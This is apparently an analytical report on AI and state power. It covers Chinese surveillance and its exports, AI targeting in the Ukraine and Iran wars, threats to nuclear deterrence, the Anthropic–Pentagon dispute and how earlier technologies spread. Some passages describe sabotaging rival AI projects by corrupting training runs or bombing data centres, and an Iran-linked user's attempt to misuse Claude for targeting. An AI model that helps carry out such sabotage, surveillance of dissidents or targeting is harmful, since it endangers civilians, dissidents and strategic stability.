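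The study compares changes in counties with and without the system. The first phase raised spending on police, prosecutors and courts by between 3.6 and 11.6 percent. The higher figure assumes that the counties differed only in permanent ways, while the lower one assumes that recent spending influenced which counties finished first. If either assumption is right, the true effect should lie between the two. Welfare, education and farm spending together grew by about 45 million yuan less per county. That is more than the extra growth in security spending, which was about 29 million yuan, so a tight budget does not explain the whole shift.

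In the second phase, counties with the new cameras each detained about 0.1 more political prisoners a year than counties without them, when the average for all counties was 0.13. That is a large proportional increase, but it amounts to only roughly 60 more people a year across the 660 pilot counties. The database lists only detentions that human rights groups and others managed to record. By 2017 the gap between the two groups of counties had closed. Xu suggests that police may have run out of dissidents to arrest, or that people may have learned to hide, but there isn't enough data to tell which explanation is right.

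### Exports of surveillance AI

*Exporting the Surveillance State via Trade in AI* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2025) covers 1,636 international deals for surveillance AI from 2008 to 2021. China was the largest exporter with 250 deals, and the United States was second with 215. The table gives the average number of deals per importing country among the world's 100 largest economies.

| Exporter | Mature democracies | Weak democracies and autocracies |
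|---|---|---|
| All countries | 18.2 | 8.5 |
| China | 1.6 | 2.2 |
| United States | 2.4 | 0.8 |

Mature democracies bought about twice as much surveillance AI in total, partly because they are richer. But autocracies and weak democracies were more likely to import it from China than one would expect from their purchases of other advanced Chinese technology, such as robots. In a year when unrest was one standard deviation higher, their chance of importing it from China rose by 7 to 10 percentage points. Beraja and colleagues found no such rise in these countries' purchases of American surveillance AI, or in mature democracies' purchases from China.

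Whether the imports keep rulers in power is much less certain. Of the 21 autocracies and weak democracies that imported more than the median amount of AI during periods of high unrest, one later became a consolidated democracy, compared with five of the 23 others. With so few countries, chance alone would produce a gap at least that large in the same direction about 11 percent of the time. Governments that bought surveillance AI during unrest also bought more Chinese weapons and held elections that were less fair. Beraja and colleagues think the AI purchases and the worse elections may both result from a ruler's decision to tighten control, and they do not claim that one caused the other.

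### Whether the results carry over

The main strength of the Chinese studies is that they compare places within one country. Every prefecture has the same ruling party, laws and censors, so these cannot explain why unrest fell more in one than in another. But such comparisons cannot measure the effect on the whole country. They would overstate it if organisers moved their protests to cities with less surveillance, and understate it if fear of the cameras spread to cities that didn't have them.

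Before it bought the AI, China also had identity numbers for nearly everyone, population databases, and police who could reach any address within hours. Facial recognition finds a name, but a government without those things may be unable to do much with it. The *Wall Street Journal* reported in 2019 that technicians from the Chinese company Huawei had helped officials in Uganda and Zambia spy on political opponents, which Huawei denied. If the report is right, the equipment was of limited use to those governments until someone showed them how to use it. Xu limits the theory to stable dictatorships without large resource incomes. A Gulf monarchy, by contrast, can afford both surveillance and generous welfare.

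### The autocrat's information problem

The historian Yuval Noah Harari suggested in 2018 that AI could give dictatorships an advantage over democracies. Twentieth-century dictatorships gathered more information than they could process in one place, but AI might let modern ones process it centrally. Advocates of AI economic planning hope for the same ability.

*Spirals of Delusion* (Farrell, Newman and Wallace, 2022) argues nearly the opposite, that AI can leave a ruler more misinformed. People who fear punishment hide what they think, and officials who fear dismissal report what their superiors want to hear. A model trained on their words repeats the same errors, but a ruler may trust it more because it seems objective. The ruler then bases policy on its output, and people have to pretend that the policy is working, which produces more misleading data. During China's Great Leap Forward in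 the late 1950s, officials reported harvests far larger than the real ones, and the state went on taking grain from starving villages. A model trained on those reports would also have overestimated the food supply.

Democracies have biased data too, but people there can complain about it in public. In the Netherlands, the tax authority wrongly accused thousands of parents of childcare benefit fraud, partly because of software that scored families for risk. Journalists, members of parliament and the parents exposed the false accusations, and the government resigned in 2021, but by then many families had lost their savings or homes.

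*The Limits of AI for Authoritarian Control* covers what Yang calls the "authoritarian data problem". Yang tested it with 10 million Weibo posts and a Chinese social media company's own model for detecting politically sensitive content, according to Crooked Timber's *Fully automated data driven authoritarianism ain’t what it’s cracked up to be* (2023). The model was less accurate where there had been more censorship and repression. Its accuracy fell further during crises because people then reveal what they really think, according to the abstract in Marginal Revolution's *Will AI boost autocratic regimes?* (2023). More data did not easily solve the problem, although data from free countries helped.

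*The Limits of Authoritarian AI*, an article in the *Journal of Democracy*, describes a hard choice that police face even with a good model. They have to decide how suspicious someone must look before the system flags them. Suppose that 1,000 people in a city of 10 million are organising protests, and that the system flags 90 percent of them and 1 percent of everybody else. It flags 900 organisers, but also about 100,000 innocent people, which creates new enemies for the state. If the police tighten the threshold until the system flags only one innocent person in 10,000, that number falls to about 1,000, but the system might find only 300 organisers and miss the other 700. According to the article, China has swung between tightening control and abruptly loosening it.

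### Newer AI and the information problem

Language models make it easier to find opponents. They are trained on text from around the world, including free countries, so they don't depend on censored posts to recognise dissent. They could also read the private messages of all 100,000 people in the example and rank them, which no police force has the staff to do. Yang's *Authoritarianism Could Poison AI* argues that better algorithms, more computing power and more data will not be enough to solve the data problem. That now looks too pessimistic about an autocrat's ability to find opponents, partly because of Yang's own result about data from free countries. *The Authoritarian Data Problem*, by Yang and Roberts, also says that such data is valuable for repressive AI.

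A ruler needs to know who the active opponents are and also how many other people would join a protest. A Stasi report of June 1989 put the number of people active in East German opposition groups at about 2,500. That October, about 70,000 people marched through Leipzig, and the security forces didn't fire. The Stasi knew its opponents well, but most of the marchers had never belonged to an opposition group, and many may not have known until that autumn that they would march. An AI model can't detect a decision that someone hasn't made yet. It might estimate how many people would join a protest that looked safe, but almost all of its evidence would come from times when protest was dangerous.

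China's protests against Covid lockdowns in November 2022 followed the same pattern on a smaller scale. Surveillance did not stop them from spreading through several cities with some of the densest camera networks in the world, but phone records and cameras then helped police trace and punish people who had taken part. Within weeks of the protests, the government dropped most of its Covid restrictions.

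Newer AI could make it harder for rulers to get accurate information. Chinese chatbots must follow the censors' rules, so a ministry that asks one about public opinion may get the official line. An official who wants to hide a failure can use a model to write convincing reports with consistent figures. Satellite images and payment records can expose some of these reports, as they can in economic planning, but this helps only if the ruler wants the bad news and officials dare to deliver it.

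In *Will AI Create Permanent Dictatorships?*, Truex describes a more hopeful view that tools such as Claude and ChatGPT weaken dictatorships because governments find them hard to censor. This view is more plausible in countries where people can use foreign models than in China, which blocks them.

### Surveillance in democracies

A democracy can also use AI surveillance to enforce its laws, which increases what Mann calls infrastructural power, and may do so without giving its leaders more freedom to act alone. London's Metropolitan Police reported 962 arrests in the year to September 2025 from vans that compare passing faces with a list of wanted people. The vans scanned more than 3 million faces and produced ten false alerts. Matching a face to a photograph is much easier than predicting who will cause trouble, so the police avoid most of the problem with thresholds.

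The limits on AI surveillance are weaker than they look on paper. In *From Democracies to Autocracies*, Sania, Ziosi and Barez (2026) examined six AI systems, including American number-plate readers, Britain's facial-recognition vans, a Chinese predictive policing platform and Russia's Sfera system. They found features that make abuse easy in both democracies and autocracies, although they had expected these features to differ greatly between the two. Officials used administrative records for policing, regulation had gaps, and staff who were supposed to check the AI's results often failed to do so properly. The cases show that elections alone don't prevent these failures, but six systems, chosen partly because they were well documented, can't show how common the failures are.

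Language models will test those limits. In March 2025 the news site Axios reported that the US State Department was using AI to review the social media accounts of tens of thousands of foreign students, looking for apparent supporters of Hamas. The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic was also partly about the use of AI for mass surveillance of Americans. Private brokers already sell much of the data needed for such surveillance, and a language model can combine it into a profile of almost anyone. American law mostly regulates how the government collects information, and does much less to regulate what it may infer from information it can buy.

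### Secure rulers and strong states

The evidence that AI helps autocrats stay in power is better than the evidence that it makes their countries stronger, and securing a ruler's power can get in the way of strengthening the country. *Why Did Putin Invade Ukraine?* presents a model in which repression makes a ruler safer for now but makes losing power later worse for him. The ruler therefore promotes loyal people over competent ones, and the state makes worse decisions. In February 2022 Russia's police had little trouble with protests against the war, but the government had badly misjudged how hard Ukraine would fight.

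China's rulers are best placed to become more secure, since they have the databases, the police and a domestic AI industry. Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates can buy similar systems and have fairly few citizens to watch, but they depend on foreign suppliers. Russian police have already used facial recognition in the Moscow metro to detain people on their way to protests. Poor autocracies such as Uganda probably gain less, because they lack the records and trained staff that made the technology useful in China.

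States whose governments already work well and quickly discover their mistakes are best placed to become stronger. Denmark and Estonia have good digital records, little corruption, and courts and newspapers that can expose a faulty system. The United States has better AI than either, but its records are spread across thousands of separate agencies, and joining them would make both administration and abuse easier. AI may make both easier in Singapore, because one party has governed it since before independence and its civil service is among the most capable in the world. China could also become much better at administration, from catching tax evaders to noticing local epidemics early, if local officials do not learn to hide things from the software as they have often hidden them from the central government.

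## Military use of AI and governments' reliance on private companies

Software that can identify a wanted person in a crowd can also be trained to identify a tank in drone video. Armies now use it this way in combat, so far mainly in the wars in Ukraine and Iran.

### Drones in Ukraine

Ukraine and Russia attack each other's troops with small explosive drones, which pilots steer using video from the drone. Jamming often cuts the radio link in the last few hundred metres, so on some Ukrainian drones the pilot marks a target on the screen and software steers the rest of the way. Kateryna Bondar of the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), an American think tank, reported in 2025 that this raised the share of drones hitting their targets from 10–20 percent to 70–80 percent. An attack that had taken eight or nine drones might take one or two.

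These estimates come from people close to the work rather than from a controlled trial. The software was also still rare. By Bondar's count, about 10,000 of the nearly 2 million drones that Ukraine bought in 2024 had it. Both armies also countered jamming more simply, with drones that trail a thin optical fibre back to the pilot. AI explains little of what drones had done in Ukraine by the end of 2024. Negele and colleagues note that many people see AI weapons there as a sign that AI is becoming central to competition between states, and they may be right about the future.

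The software replaces some of the pilot's skill and reduces the number of drones wasted, but armies still need soldiers to hold trenches. Ukraine has roughly a quarter of Russia's population, and in 2024 it lowered its conscription age from 27 to 25 because it was short of infantry.

### Targeting in Iran

The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026. American forces used the Maven Smart System, a program from the data company Palantir, to choose targets. According to the Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*, Maven combined radar signals, satellite and drone images, intercepted communications and other data on enemy positions. Anthropic's language model Claude ran inside it. The Decoder, citing the *Washington Post*, reports that the system suggested hundreds of targets, gave their coordinates and ranked them by importance. According to DefenseScoop,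 the American commander, Admiral Brad Cooper, said that people made every final decision to fire, but that AI had cut some steps from hours or days to seconds.

AI mainly replaced the work of analysts. According to Rudaw, Palantir's chief technology officer, Shyam Sankar, said that preparing a thousand targets for the 2003 invasion of Iraq took 50 to 100 analysts six months, and that one person did the equivalent in two weeks in 2026. That would cut the labour required by a factor of 650 to 1,300. But Sankar's company sells the product, and he did not explain what he counted in the comparison.

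The number of strikes is better documented. American forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, ten times what was possible before Maven, according to CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*. The White House counted more than 13,000 after 38 days. It is harder to say how much AI contributed. The United States had planned for a war with Iran for decades, so many of the first day's targets may have been on existing lists. The invasion of Iraq also opened with hundreds of cruise missiles in a day, after months of preparation.

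The same figures suggest that analysis soon stopped limiting the number of strikes. Rudaw reports that Maven could process 5,000 targets a day once it included language models, up from fewer than 100 before it used AI. Over the 38 days, American forces struck about 340 targets a day, or 7 percent of Maven's capacity. Something else limited the strikes, perhaps the number of aircraft, weapons or targets worth hitting.

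Faster strikes did not win the war. The first day's attacks killed Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei. But O'Connor (2026) reports in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* that nearly nine months later, Iran was still attacking American forces in the region and tankers in the Strait of Hormuz. Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official whom O'Connor interviewed, thinks leaders confused the speed and scale of strikes with victory. Maven could rank targets, but it was not built to predict whether destroying them would make Iran give in. AI forecasters are also weak at such questions about the effects of one's own actions.

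There is also no good evidence that AI made the strikes more accurate. On the first day, an American cruise missile hit a school in the town of Minab and killed at least 168 people, many of them children. GZERO Media reports that outdated intelligence was the likely cause and that nobody has shown AI played a part. The speed of targeting could still make such mistakes more common, because a person who approves hundreds of targets a day has little time to check how old the intelligence is. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026) examined early American use of Maven in Somalia and found no evidence that it reduced harm to civilians.

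### What armies still need

In both wars, AI saved skilled labour, but the armies' existing personnel and machines still did most of the physical work. This resembles the stage in the economic models at which AI can do only cognitive work. Extra analysis is worth most to a state that has the aircraft, missiles and drones to act on it. A Tomahawk cruise missile costs about $2 million, so hitting 1,000 targets with Tomahawks would cost about $2 billion, no matter how little it cost to find them.

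A large population therefore loses more of its value for some military tasks than for others. A small air force no longer needs hundreds of intelligence officers to plan a large campaign, but an army that has to hold territory still needs infantry. Money and factories gain value, because an army that finds targets faster uses up its weapons faster. This favours the United States at the start of a war, since it has large stocks of precision weapons and the sensors to aim them, but would favour China in a long war, since China has far more manufacturing capacity.

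Weaker states can use commercial AI too. An Iran-linked user tried to use Claude to target American naval forces, according to Anthropic's account in CBS News' *AI makes it "easier than ever" for adversaries to target U.S. military*. A model can supply some of the expertise that such an attack needs, but not the satellites and missiles.

Buying AI is often easier than getting an army to use it. For *AI and International Security*, an OpenAI study, Pruet, Makanju and colleagues (2026) interviewed senior national security officials, who often named adoption as the decisive factor. Richard Danzig, a former secretary of the navy, compared an army that cannot absorb AI to someone at a feast with their jaw wired shut.

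### Could AI overturn nuclear deterrence?

Nuclear weapons deter an attack if enough of them would survive it to destroy the attacker's cities. A state with a large AI lead might try to escape this threat by destroying its rival's weapons before launch, shooting down any that remain in flight, or both.

A disarming strike has to work almost perfectly. Suppose the rival has $N$ launchers and the attacker destroys each one with probability $p$, independently of the others. The chance that none survives is

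$$P = p^{N}$$

An attacker with a 99 percent chance of destroying each of 200 launchers has only a 13 percent chance of destroying them all. At 99.9 percent per launcher, that chance rises to 82 percent, which still leaves nearly one chance in five of losing at least one city. Missile defence would offer limited protection. If one submarine survived and fired 12 missiles, a defence with a 90 percent chance of stopping each missile would have only a 28 percent chance of stopping all 12.

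Submarines are the hardest launchers to find. Light and most radio waves fade quickly in seawater, so navies rely mainly on sound. But modern submarines are very quiet, and layers of warm and cold water bend what little sound they make. A sighting also goes out of date quickly, because a submarine moving at only 9 kilometres an hour could be anywhere in an area larger than Greece a day later.

Mobile launchers on land are easier to see than submarines but can hide in tunnels and forests or among decoys. During the 1991 Gulf War, coalition aircraft flew more than a thousand sorties against Iraq's Scud missiles without one confirmed kill of a mobile launcher. Sensors have improved much since then, but an intercontinental missile takes about half an hour to arrive, and a truck driving at 40 kilometres an hour can move 20 kilometres in that time. The attacker would have to track every truck and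 submarine at once, and the rival might launch as soon as it saw the missiles coming.

The political scientists Keir Lieber and Daryl Press argued in 2017 that better sensors and more accurate weapons were already making nuclear arsenals easier to destroy. AI could speed this up by searching every satellite image as it arrives and learning each crew's habits. Pruet and colleagues ask what would happen if AI sped up progress in undersea sensing tenfold from 2030. By 2040, the field would have made a century of progress at the current pace, before the last of America's twelve planned Columbia-class submarines had gone on its first deployment. This scenario is not a forecast, but it illustrates a real weakness, which is that navies design submarines to stay hidden for decades and cannot redesign them every year.

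James Fearon, whose work on bargaining explains why states fight, doubts that any of this would make a first strike reliable. In his chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), he argues that such a strike would be extremely complex and that the attacker could never test its plan under real conditions. The defender could also respond with decoys, random movements, command systems cut off from outside networks, and other ways of delivering a bomb.

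The point about testing is strong but incomplete. A leading state might learn a good deal about whether its sensors worked by practising on its own submarines and following its rival's in peacetime, but it could not rehearse destroying everything within minutes. It would also have to deploy new sensors at sea in large numbers, which takes factories and ships and gives the rival time to notice.

A cyberattack on the rival's command system is more worrying, because the formula above assumes that launchers fail one at a time. If a single flaw stopped every launch order, the number of launchers would not matter. Disconnected systems and crews with authority to fire without new orders reduce this danger, but giving crews that authority makes an unauthorised launch more likely.

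On present evidence, Russia and the United States could keep their nuclear deterrents through a period of rapid AI progress, and China probably could as its arsenal grows. North Korea's deterrent is much more vulnerable because the country is small and has few launchers. If Fearon is right, even a state with an enormous economic and conventional military lead could not safely invade a nuclear-armed peer, though it could still take over that peer's export markets or outspend it everywhere else. Fearon is more worried that AGI could help small groups make biological or chemical weapons and help outsiders turn a society against itself.

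### Deterrence by sabotage

Leaders' beliefs about a rival's capabilities may matter as much as the capabilities themselves. Karl Mueller, another contributor to the volume by Kreps and colleagues, points out that a government might attack because it feared, even mistakenly, that a rival was about to gain the ability to launch a disarming strike. Sarah Kreps thinks the danger is greatest while nobody knows how far along anyone is, so a faster and more open race might be safer. Miles Brundage, by contrast, argues that racing makes companies and states careless. His view seems stronger here, since racing states have little reason to be open.

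In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argued that this fear could be a source of stability. No major power would let a rival develop AI far beyond human ability on its own, because the rival could then dominate everyone else or lose control of the system. States would therefore sabotage any rival project that came close. They might begin by spying and secretly corrupting a training run, then launch cyberattacks on data centres and power plants, and bomb the data centres as a last resort. The leading state would expect this and hold back. The three called this "mutual assured AI malfunction", after the mutual assured destruction of the Cold War.

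If it worked, sabotage would be a far stronger policy than the denial in Sytsma's simulations, which only slowed the leader slightly. But there are several reasons to doubt that it would work:

- A rival has to know when to act. Missile tests are visible from space, while a better training method may exist only in a few researchers' files.
- Damage may not last. Developers save copies of a model as they train it, so a corrupted run might cost them days. The Stuxnet computer worm wrecked about a thousand of Iran's uranium centrifuges around 2010, and Iran replaced them.
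- Bombing a data centre in a nuclear-armed country risks nuclear war, so the threat is hard to believe. Covert sabotage is easier to believe but also easier for the leader to survive.
- The leader can harden its sites, spread its chips over more of them, or rush to finish before anyone attacks.

Mueller considers how the leader could discourage such attacks: by protecting its sites, threatening to retaliate, or offering rivals benefits such as more openness or a share of the technology. Threatening retaliation is the weakest of these options against secret attacks, because the leader may not know whom to punish. Sharing the technology might do more for stability, but it would reduce the leader's advantage.

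The threat of sabotage probably gives China and Russia some influence over an American project, at least while AI depends on large, visible data centres. It gives middle powers much less, because they could not do as much damage or withstand the response.

### Anthropic and the Pentagon

In the United States, private companies own the AI, although the discussion so far has treated the leading state as the owner. Segal reports in *The AI Balance of Power* that the federal government spent about $3.3 billion on AI research outside defence in the 2025 fiscal year, while American private investment in AI exceeded $109 billion in 2024. The government had more say over nuclear physics, space travel and the internet because it had paid for much of the early work on them.

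The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon was the first serious test of who decides how the American military uses advanced AI. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) sets out the facts. Defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and in July 2025 Anthropic won a Pentagon agreement worth up to $200 million. That autumn the Pentagon asked Anthropic to allow "all lawful uses" of Claude. Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but still barred Claude's use for lethal autonomous warfare, which it thought the model could not yet do reliably, and for mass surveillance of Americans, which it thought existing law did not properly address.

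On 24 February 2026 Pete Hegseth, the US secretary of war, gave Anthropic three days to agree to provide Claude without restrictions. If it refused, he would declare it a "supply chain risk", a label Congress created to keep saboteurs out of military systems, or he might use the Defense Production Act, a Cold War law on industrial supplies, to force it to comply. The threats were at odds, since the first treated Anthropic as a danger to national security and the second treated it as essential.

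Anthropic refused. On 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, and Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do business with it. The government allowed six months to phase out Claude, which was still in use when the war in Iran began on 28 February. Responsible Statecraft's *US used 'Claude' to strike over 1000 targets in first 24 hours* explains that Maven depended on Claude too heavily for it to be removed quickly.

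The courts have since disagreed:

| Date in 2026 | Court | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 8 April | Federal appeals court in Washington | Refuses to suspend the Pentagon's exclusion of Anthropic during the case |
| 27 August | Federal district court in California | Rules that the government unlawfully punished Anthropic for its public criticism |
| 25 September | Federal appeals court in Washington | Upholds the exclusion under a different law, by two votes to one |
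| 13 October | Federal appeals court in Washington | Receives Anthropic's request for a rehearing by the full court |

In California, the government conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose workings nobody can fully inspect. Its remaining argument was that it could not trust the company, and Judge Rita Lin found that this did not justify such sweeping penalties. The D.C. Circuit majority held that the Pentagon had "ample support" for seeing a security risk, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). The request for a rehearing was still pending on 20 November, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the full court would probably take the case.

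Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, reasonably objects that an army cannot base its plans on a supplier that reserves control over lawful military uses. Elected leaders, unlike company executives, answer to voters for how they fight. But the Pentagon could have addressed this concern by buying from another supplier, as Judge Lin said it was free to do. OpenAI announced its own deal with the Pentagon within hours of the break.

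Anthropic also had less control over the military than the argument suggested. Its restrictions existed only in the contract. Once the Pentagon had a copy of Claude on its own systems, the company could not see what users asked, change the model or switch it off. Its power came from being able to supply or withhold the next model. In April, weeks after the ban, White House officials were discussing cooperation on Anthropic's new Mythos model, and news reports indicated that the National Security Agency (NSA), which breaks foreign codes and protects American ones, had begun to use it.

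### The request to pause cryptography research

For decades, only a few states could break codes at the highest level. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (July 2026) described how Mythos had found better attacks on HAWK, a new digital signature scheme, and on a simplified version of AES, the most widely used cipher of its type. Neither attack threatened systems in use.

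Further progress came faster than the companies expected. In early December the *New York Times* reported that the NSA had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their cryptography research, and *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) gives a similar account. Anthropic, OpenAI and to a lesser extent Google had told the government that they might plausibly break important encryption if they put enough computing power into it. The administration wanted a pause partly because it feared that China would steal the work, and it is unclear whether every company agreed. On 5 December OpenAI and Anthropic said that they had independently found weaknesses in some of the encryption that protects the internet, and that the public faced no immediate threat. Three days later the NSA disputed that it was slowing AI, according to *NSA says it isn't slowing AI* (Barrett, 2026).

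If the reports are right, private companies reached a capability of great value to any intelligence service, and the government learned of it only because the companies chose to disclose it. The government then made a request rather than giving an order. But VandeHei also reports that the NSA examines unreleased models more closely than the public knows, and that the administration has rejected or pulled back several. The American government may thus have more control in practice than it has by law. The episode also weakens the case for deterrence by sabotage, because the discussions stayed secret from the summer until December. If a few months' lead can be decisive, a rival that learned of them only then could be too late to act.

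### How far a government can command its companies

China's leaders have more formal power over companies. Under a policy of military-civil fusion, they have spent a decade speeding the transfer of civilian technology such as AI to the armed forces, as Segal describes. A 2017 law requires organisations to assist the intelligence services. Since 2021, makers of network products have had to report security flaws in them to a ministry within two days, whereas the American companies volunteered what they had found. If a Chinese company publicly refused the military, as Anthropic did, and then sued, it would have little hope of winning.

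But the Chinese government can only get from companies what they are able to produce. It can order a developer to share its best model, but the order won't supply the advanced chips the developer lacks. Companies that work openly with the military also risk American sanctions, so those with foreign customers have a reason to avoid such work. Fear of the state can also discourage investment, as it did after regulators stopped the share sale of Alibaba's financial affiliate in 2020.

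A government has the most dependable control over a model when it holds a copy and enough chips to run it. The company then cannot withdraw the model in the middle of a war, though the copy will soon be out of date. Having several suppliers also helps, as the Pentagon found, and so does employing people who can test a model without the company's help. VandeHei thinks the NSA is the only part of the American government that can do such testing at the highest level.

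Compelling a company to keep inventing is harder. A government can seize a data centre, but researchers can resign, work slowly or move abroad. Employees of OpenAI and Google filed a brief supporting Anthropic, a competitor, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. The need for willing researchers gives companies some protection from compulsion, which would weaken if AI took over most AI research. Until then, Washington gains most from its companies when they cooperate willingly. Segal warns that political pressure on them could slow innovation and make foreign customers trust American technology less.

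Those customers include most of the world's armed forces, which can depend on both a foreign company and its government. In 2022 SpaceX declined to extend its Starlink internet service for a Ukrainian naval drone attack on the Russian fleet near Crimea. In March 2025 the American government temporarily cut off Ukraine's access to commercial satellite images it had been supplying. A middle power whose army relies on rented American AI could lose access through a decision by the company or by the American government.

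## Which states gained from earlier technologies

The United States has most of the leading AI companies, but other states can copy, buy or rent much of what those companies make. The lasting power the United States gains from this lead depends partly on whether a state benefits more from developing a technology first or from using it widely. Scholars of earlier industrial revolutions disagree about which matters more.

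In the older account, a state gains power by dominating the newest industry. The Foundation for American Innovation's *From Laboratory to Hegemony* quotes the political scientist Daniel Drezner's summary that great powers became hegemons "through a near-monopoly on innovation in leading sectors". As long as foreigners cannot make the same goods, the leader earns high profits, which it can spend on research or warships. The gains come early and shrink as others catch up. Wellisz (2024) recalls in *Tomorrow's Electricity* that American policymakers in the 1980s feared Japan would overtake the United States in this way, through consumer electronics and semiconductors.

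Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, argued in a 2024 book that the state that gains most is the one that spreads a general-purpose technology, such as electricity, through most of its economy. In China Leadership Monitor's *CLM Insights Interview with Jeffrey Ding*, he explains that technologies matter only once they reach the people who could use them, and that people in nearly every industry could use electricity. If a new industry that makes up 3 percent of an economy doubles its output, the economy grows by 3 percent. A technology that made the other 97 percent a tenth more productive would add almost 10 percent.

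The wider gain takes decades, because firms have to redesign their work and find people who understand the technology. Ding thinks countries differ mainly in their "skill infrastructure", meaning the schools, courses and professional bodies that teach large numbers of ordinary engineers to use the technology. He thinks this matters more than having a few brilliant inventors.

### Britain in the first industrial revolution

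States that industrialised early gained much more economic and territorial power. The American think tank CNAS (2021) reports that in 1790 Europe and India each had about a quarter of the world's manufacturing output, and China about a third. By 1900 Europe had 62 percent, China 6 percent and India less than 2 percent. By 1914 Europeans occupied or controlled more than 80 percent of the world's land.

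Ding argues that Britain did better than its European rivals because machinery spread through many industries. The usual explanation is that it dominated cotton textiles, the new industry of the time. France had excellent scientists and elite engineering schools, but Britain had more mechanics who could build, repair and adapt machines. Mechanics' institutes taught them in evening lectures, and trade associations put engineers in touch with scientists and entrepreneurs.

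This case cannot show which of the two accounts is right, because Britain both led in cotton and spread machinery widely. Ding told ECIPE (2025), a Brussels think tank, that the book does not fully explain why Britain became a great power. He assumes that technology drove Britain's rise and examines how new technology made it the most productive economy.

### The United States and Germany in the second

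Germany led a new industry, but the United States became the most productive economy. By 1913 German firms made more than four-fifths of the world's synthetic dyes, and German universities trained the best chemists. Jeffrey Ding attributes the American lead to machine tools, which cut metal parts so precisely that any copy of a part would fit any copy of the product. American manufacturers used these tools first to make guns, then sewing machines, bicycles and cars. After 1862 the federal government gave the states land to pay for colleges that taught engineering, which helped supply the people who could run such factories.

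Better factories probably don't explain why the American economy overtook Britain's. *Labor Productivity in Britain and America During the Nineteenth Century* (Broadberry and Irwin) finds that American industry already produced substantially more per worker than British industry in 1840. The whole American economy decisively overtook Britain's only in the 1890s. *How Did the United States and Germany Overtake Britain?* (Broadberry, 1998) finds that both countries overtook Britain largely by moving workers off farms and improving their services.

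A country can become more productive when workers move from farms to other jobs, even if none of its factories improve. Suppose a farm worker produces 50 units and every other worker produces 100. With half of the workforce on farms, the average is 75. If that share falls to a fifth, the average rises to 90.

Broadberry's work seriously challenges Ding's choice of machine tools, but it is less of a problem for the idea that wide use of a technology matters. In *Market Services and the Productivity Race, 1850–2000*, Broadberry says that services became productive by adopting high-volume, low-margin methods, a change across much of the economy rather than a lead in one new industry. Machines also helped American farms manage with fewer people.

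Germany's lead in the chemical industry did not make it the richest country per head, but it helped Germany to fight for four years in the First World War. The British navy cut Germany off from the Chilean nitrates it used to make explosives. German chemists had recently learned to make ammonia from nitrogen in the air, and without that process the army might have run out of ammunition. A state with the best AI could likewise gain an important military or intelligence capability long before its economy had changed much.

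### Japan and the United States in computing

Japanese firms did as well in consumer electronics and memory chips as Americans had feared, but Japan never overtook the United States. Ding argues that American businesses adopted computers more widely, especially in services, and that American universities trained far more people in computer science. In 1987 the economist Robert Solow remarked that computers were visible everywhere except in the productivity statistics, and the American productivity boom did not arrive until the 1990s.

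In *Jeffrey Ding's Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (Drezner, Wei and colleagues, 2025), a debate about the book, David Kang offers simpler explanations, including that Japan had far fewer people and that its governments put off economic reforms. Japan's economy grew by only about 1 percent a year between 1990 and 2019. At 3 percent, it would have reached about $11 trillion instead of $6.2 trillion.

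Ding replies that Japan was a real challenger, since in the early 1990s its GDP per head peaked at around 85 percent of the American level and its total GDP at 71 percent. But these figures cannot be on the same basis, because a country with half of America's population and 85 percent of its GDP per head has a total GDP about 43 percent as large. The 71 percent reflects exchange rates at a time when the yen was very expensive. Kang is therefore right that Japan was unlikely to match the United States in total output. But Kang's point doesn't explain why Japan's productivity stopped catching up. Ding's account is one of several possible explanations. Another is the collapse of Japanese share and land prices after 1990, which left the banks with bad loans for a decade.

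Kang thinks China is a stronger challenger because it has four times as many people, so it could match American output with a quarter of the income per head. Ding answers that efficiency counts as well as size, which is also why Beckley multiplies GDP by GDP per head. Ding expects the United States to spread AI more successfully than China because it has a broader base of software engineers. But Kang points out that Ding's own book attributes 78 percent of China's growth between 1978 and 2007 to rising productivity. A country with that record may be good at adopting technology too.

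### Who adopts new ways of fighting

The political scientist Michael Horowitz, in *The Diffusion of Military Power* (2010), argues that the spread of a military innovation depends on how much it costs and how much an organisation has to change to use it. Expensive innovations favour rich states, while those that require major changes favour newer or more flexible organisations, which have less to give up.

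Nuclear weapons were very expensive but required little reorganisation, so they widened the gap between the major powers and everyone else. Suicide bombing is cheap but disrupts the group that uses it, which loses members and expertise with each attack. Al-Qaeda adopted it, while older groups such as the Provisional IRA in Northern Ireland and ETA in the Basque Country did not. In 1906 Britain launched HMS Dreadnought, the first of a new type of battleship, which made much of its own large fleet out of date. This helped Germany narrow the gap with Britain, because Germany had less to replace.

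Britain also invented the aircraft carrier, in 1918, but gained less from it than others did. The Royal Navy was the best at using battleships, and its admirals at first saw carriers mainly as a source of aircraft to spot targets for them. Horowitz (2018), in *Artificial Intelligence, International Competition, and the Balance of Power*, describes how the American and Japanese navies, which had less invested in battleships, turned the carrier into a floating airfield that could attack on its own. Their flexibility let them learn to use carriers first, but they also needed money and industry to keep fighting with them. After Japan used its carriers brilliantly at Pearl Harbor in 1941, the United States built far more of them than Japan could.

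Horowitz expects AI to follow both patterns, depending on how militaries use it. An early version of Maven, which searched drone video, was easy to accept because it threatened nobody's status. Replacing crewed aircraft with swarms of drones would threaten the pilots who run many air forces. The US military had already declined to fund the X-47B, a drone that could take off from and land on a carrier by itself. Training a model takes expensive hardware, which favours rich states, but poorer states could more easily adopt a finished model because it takes much less computing power to run and is easy to copy.

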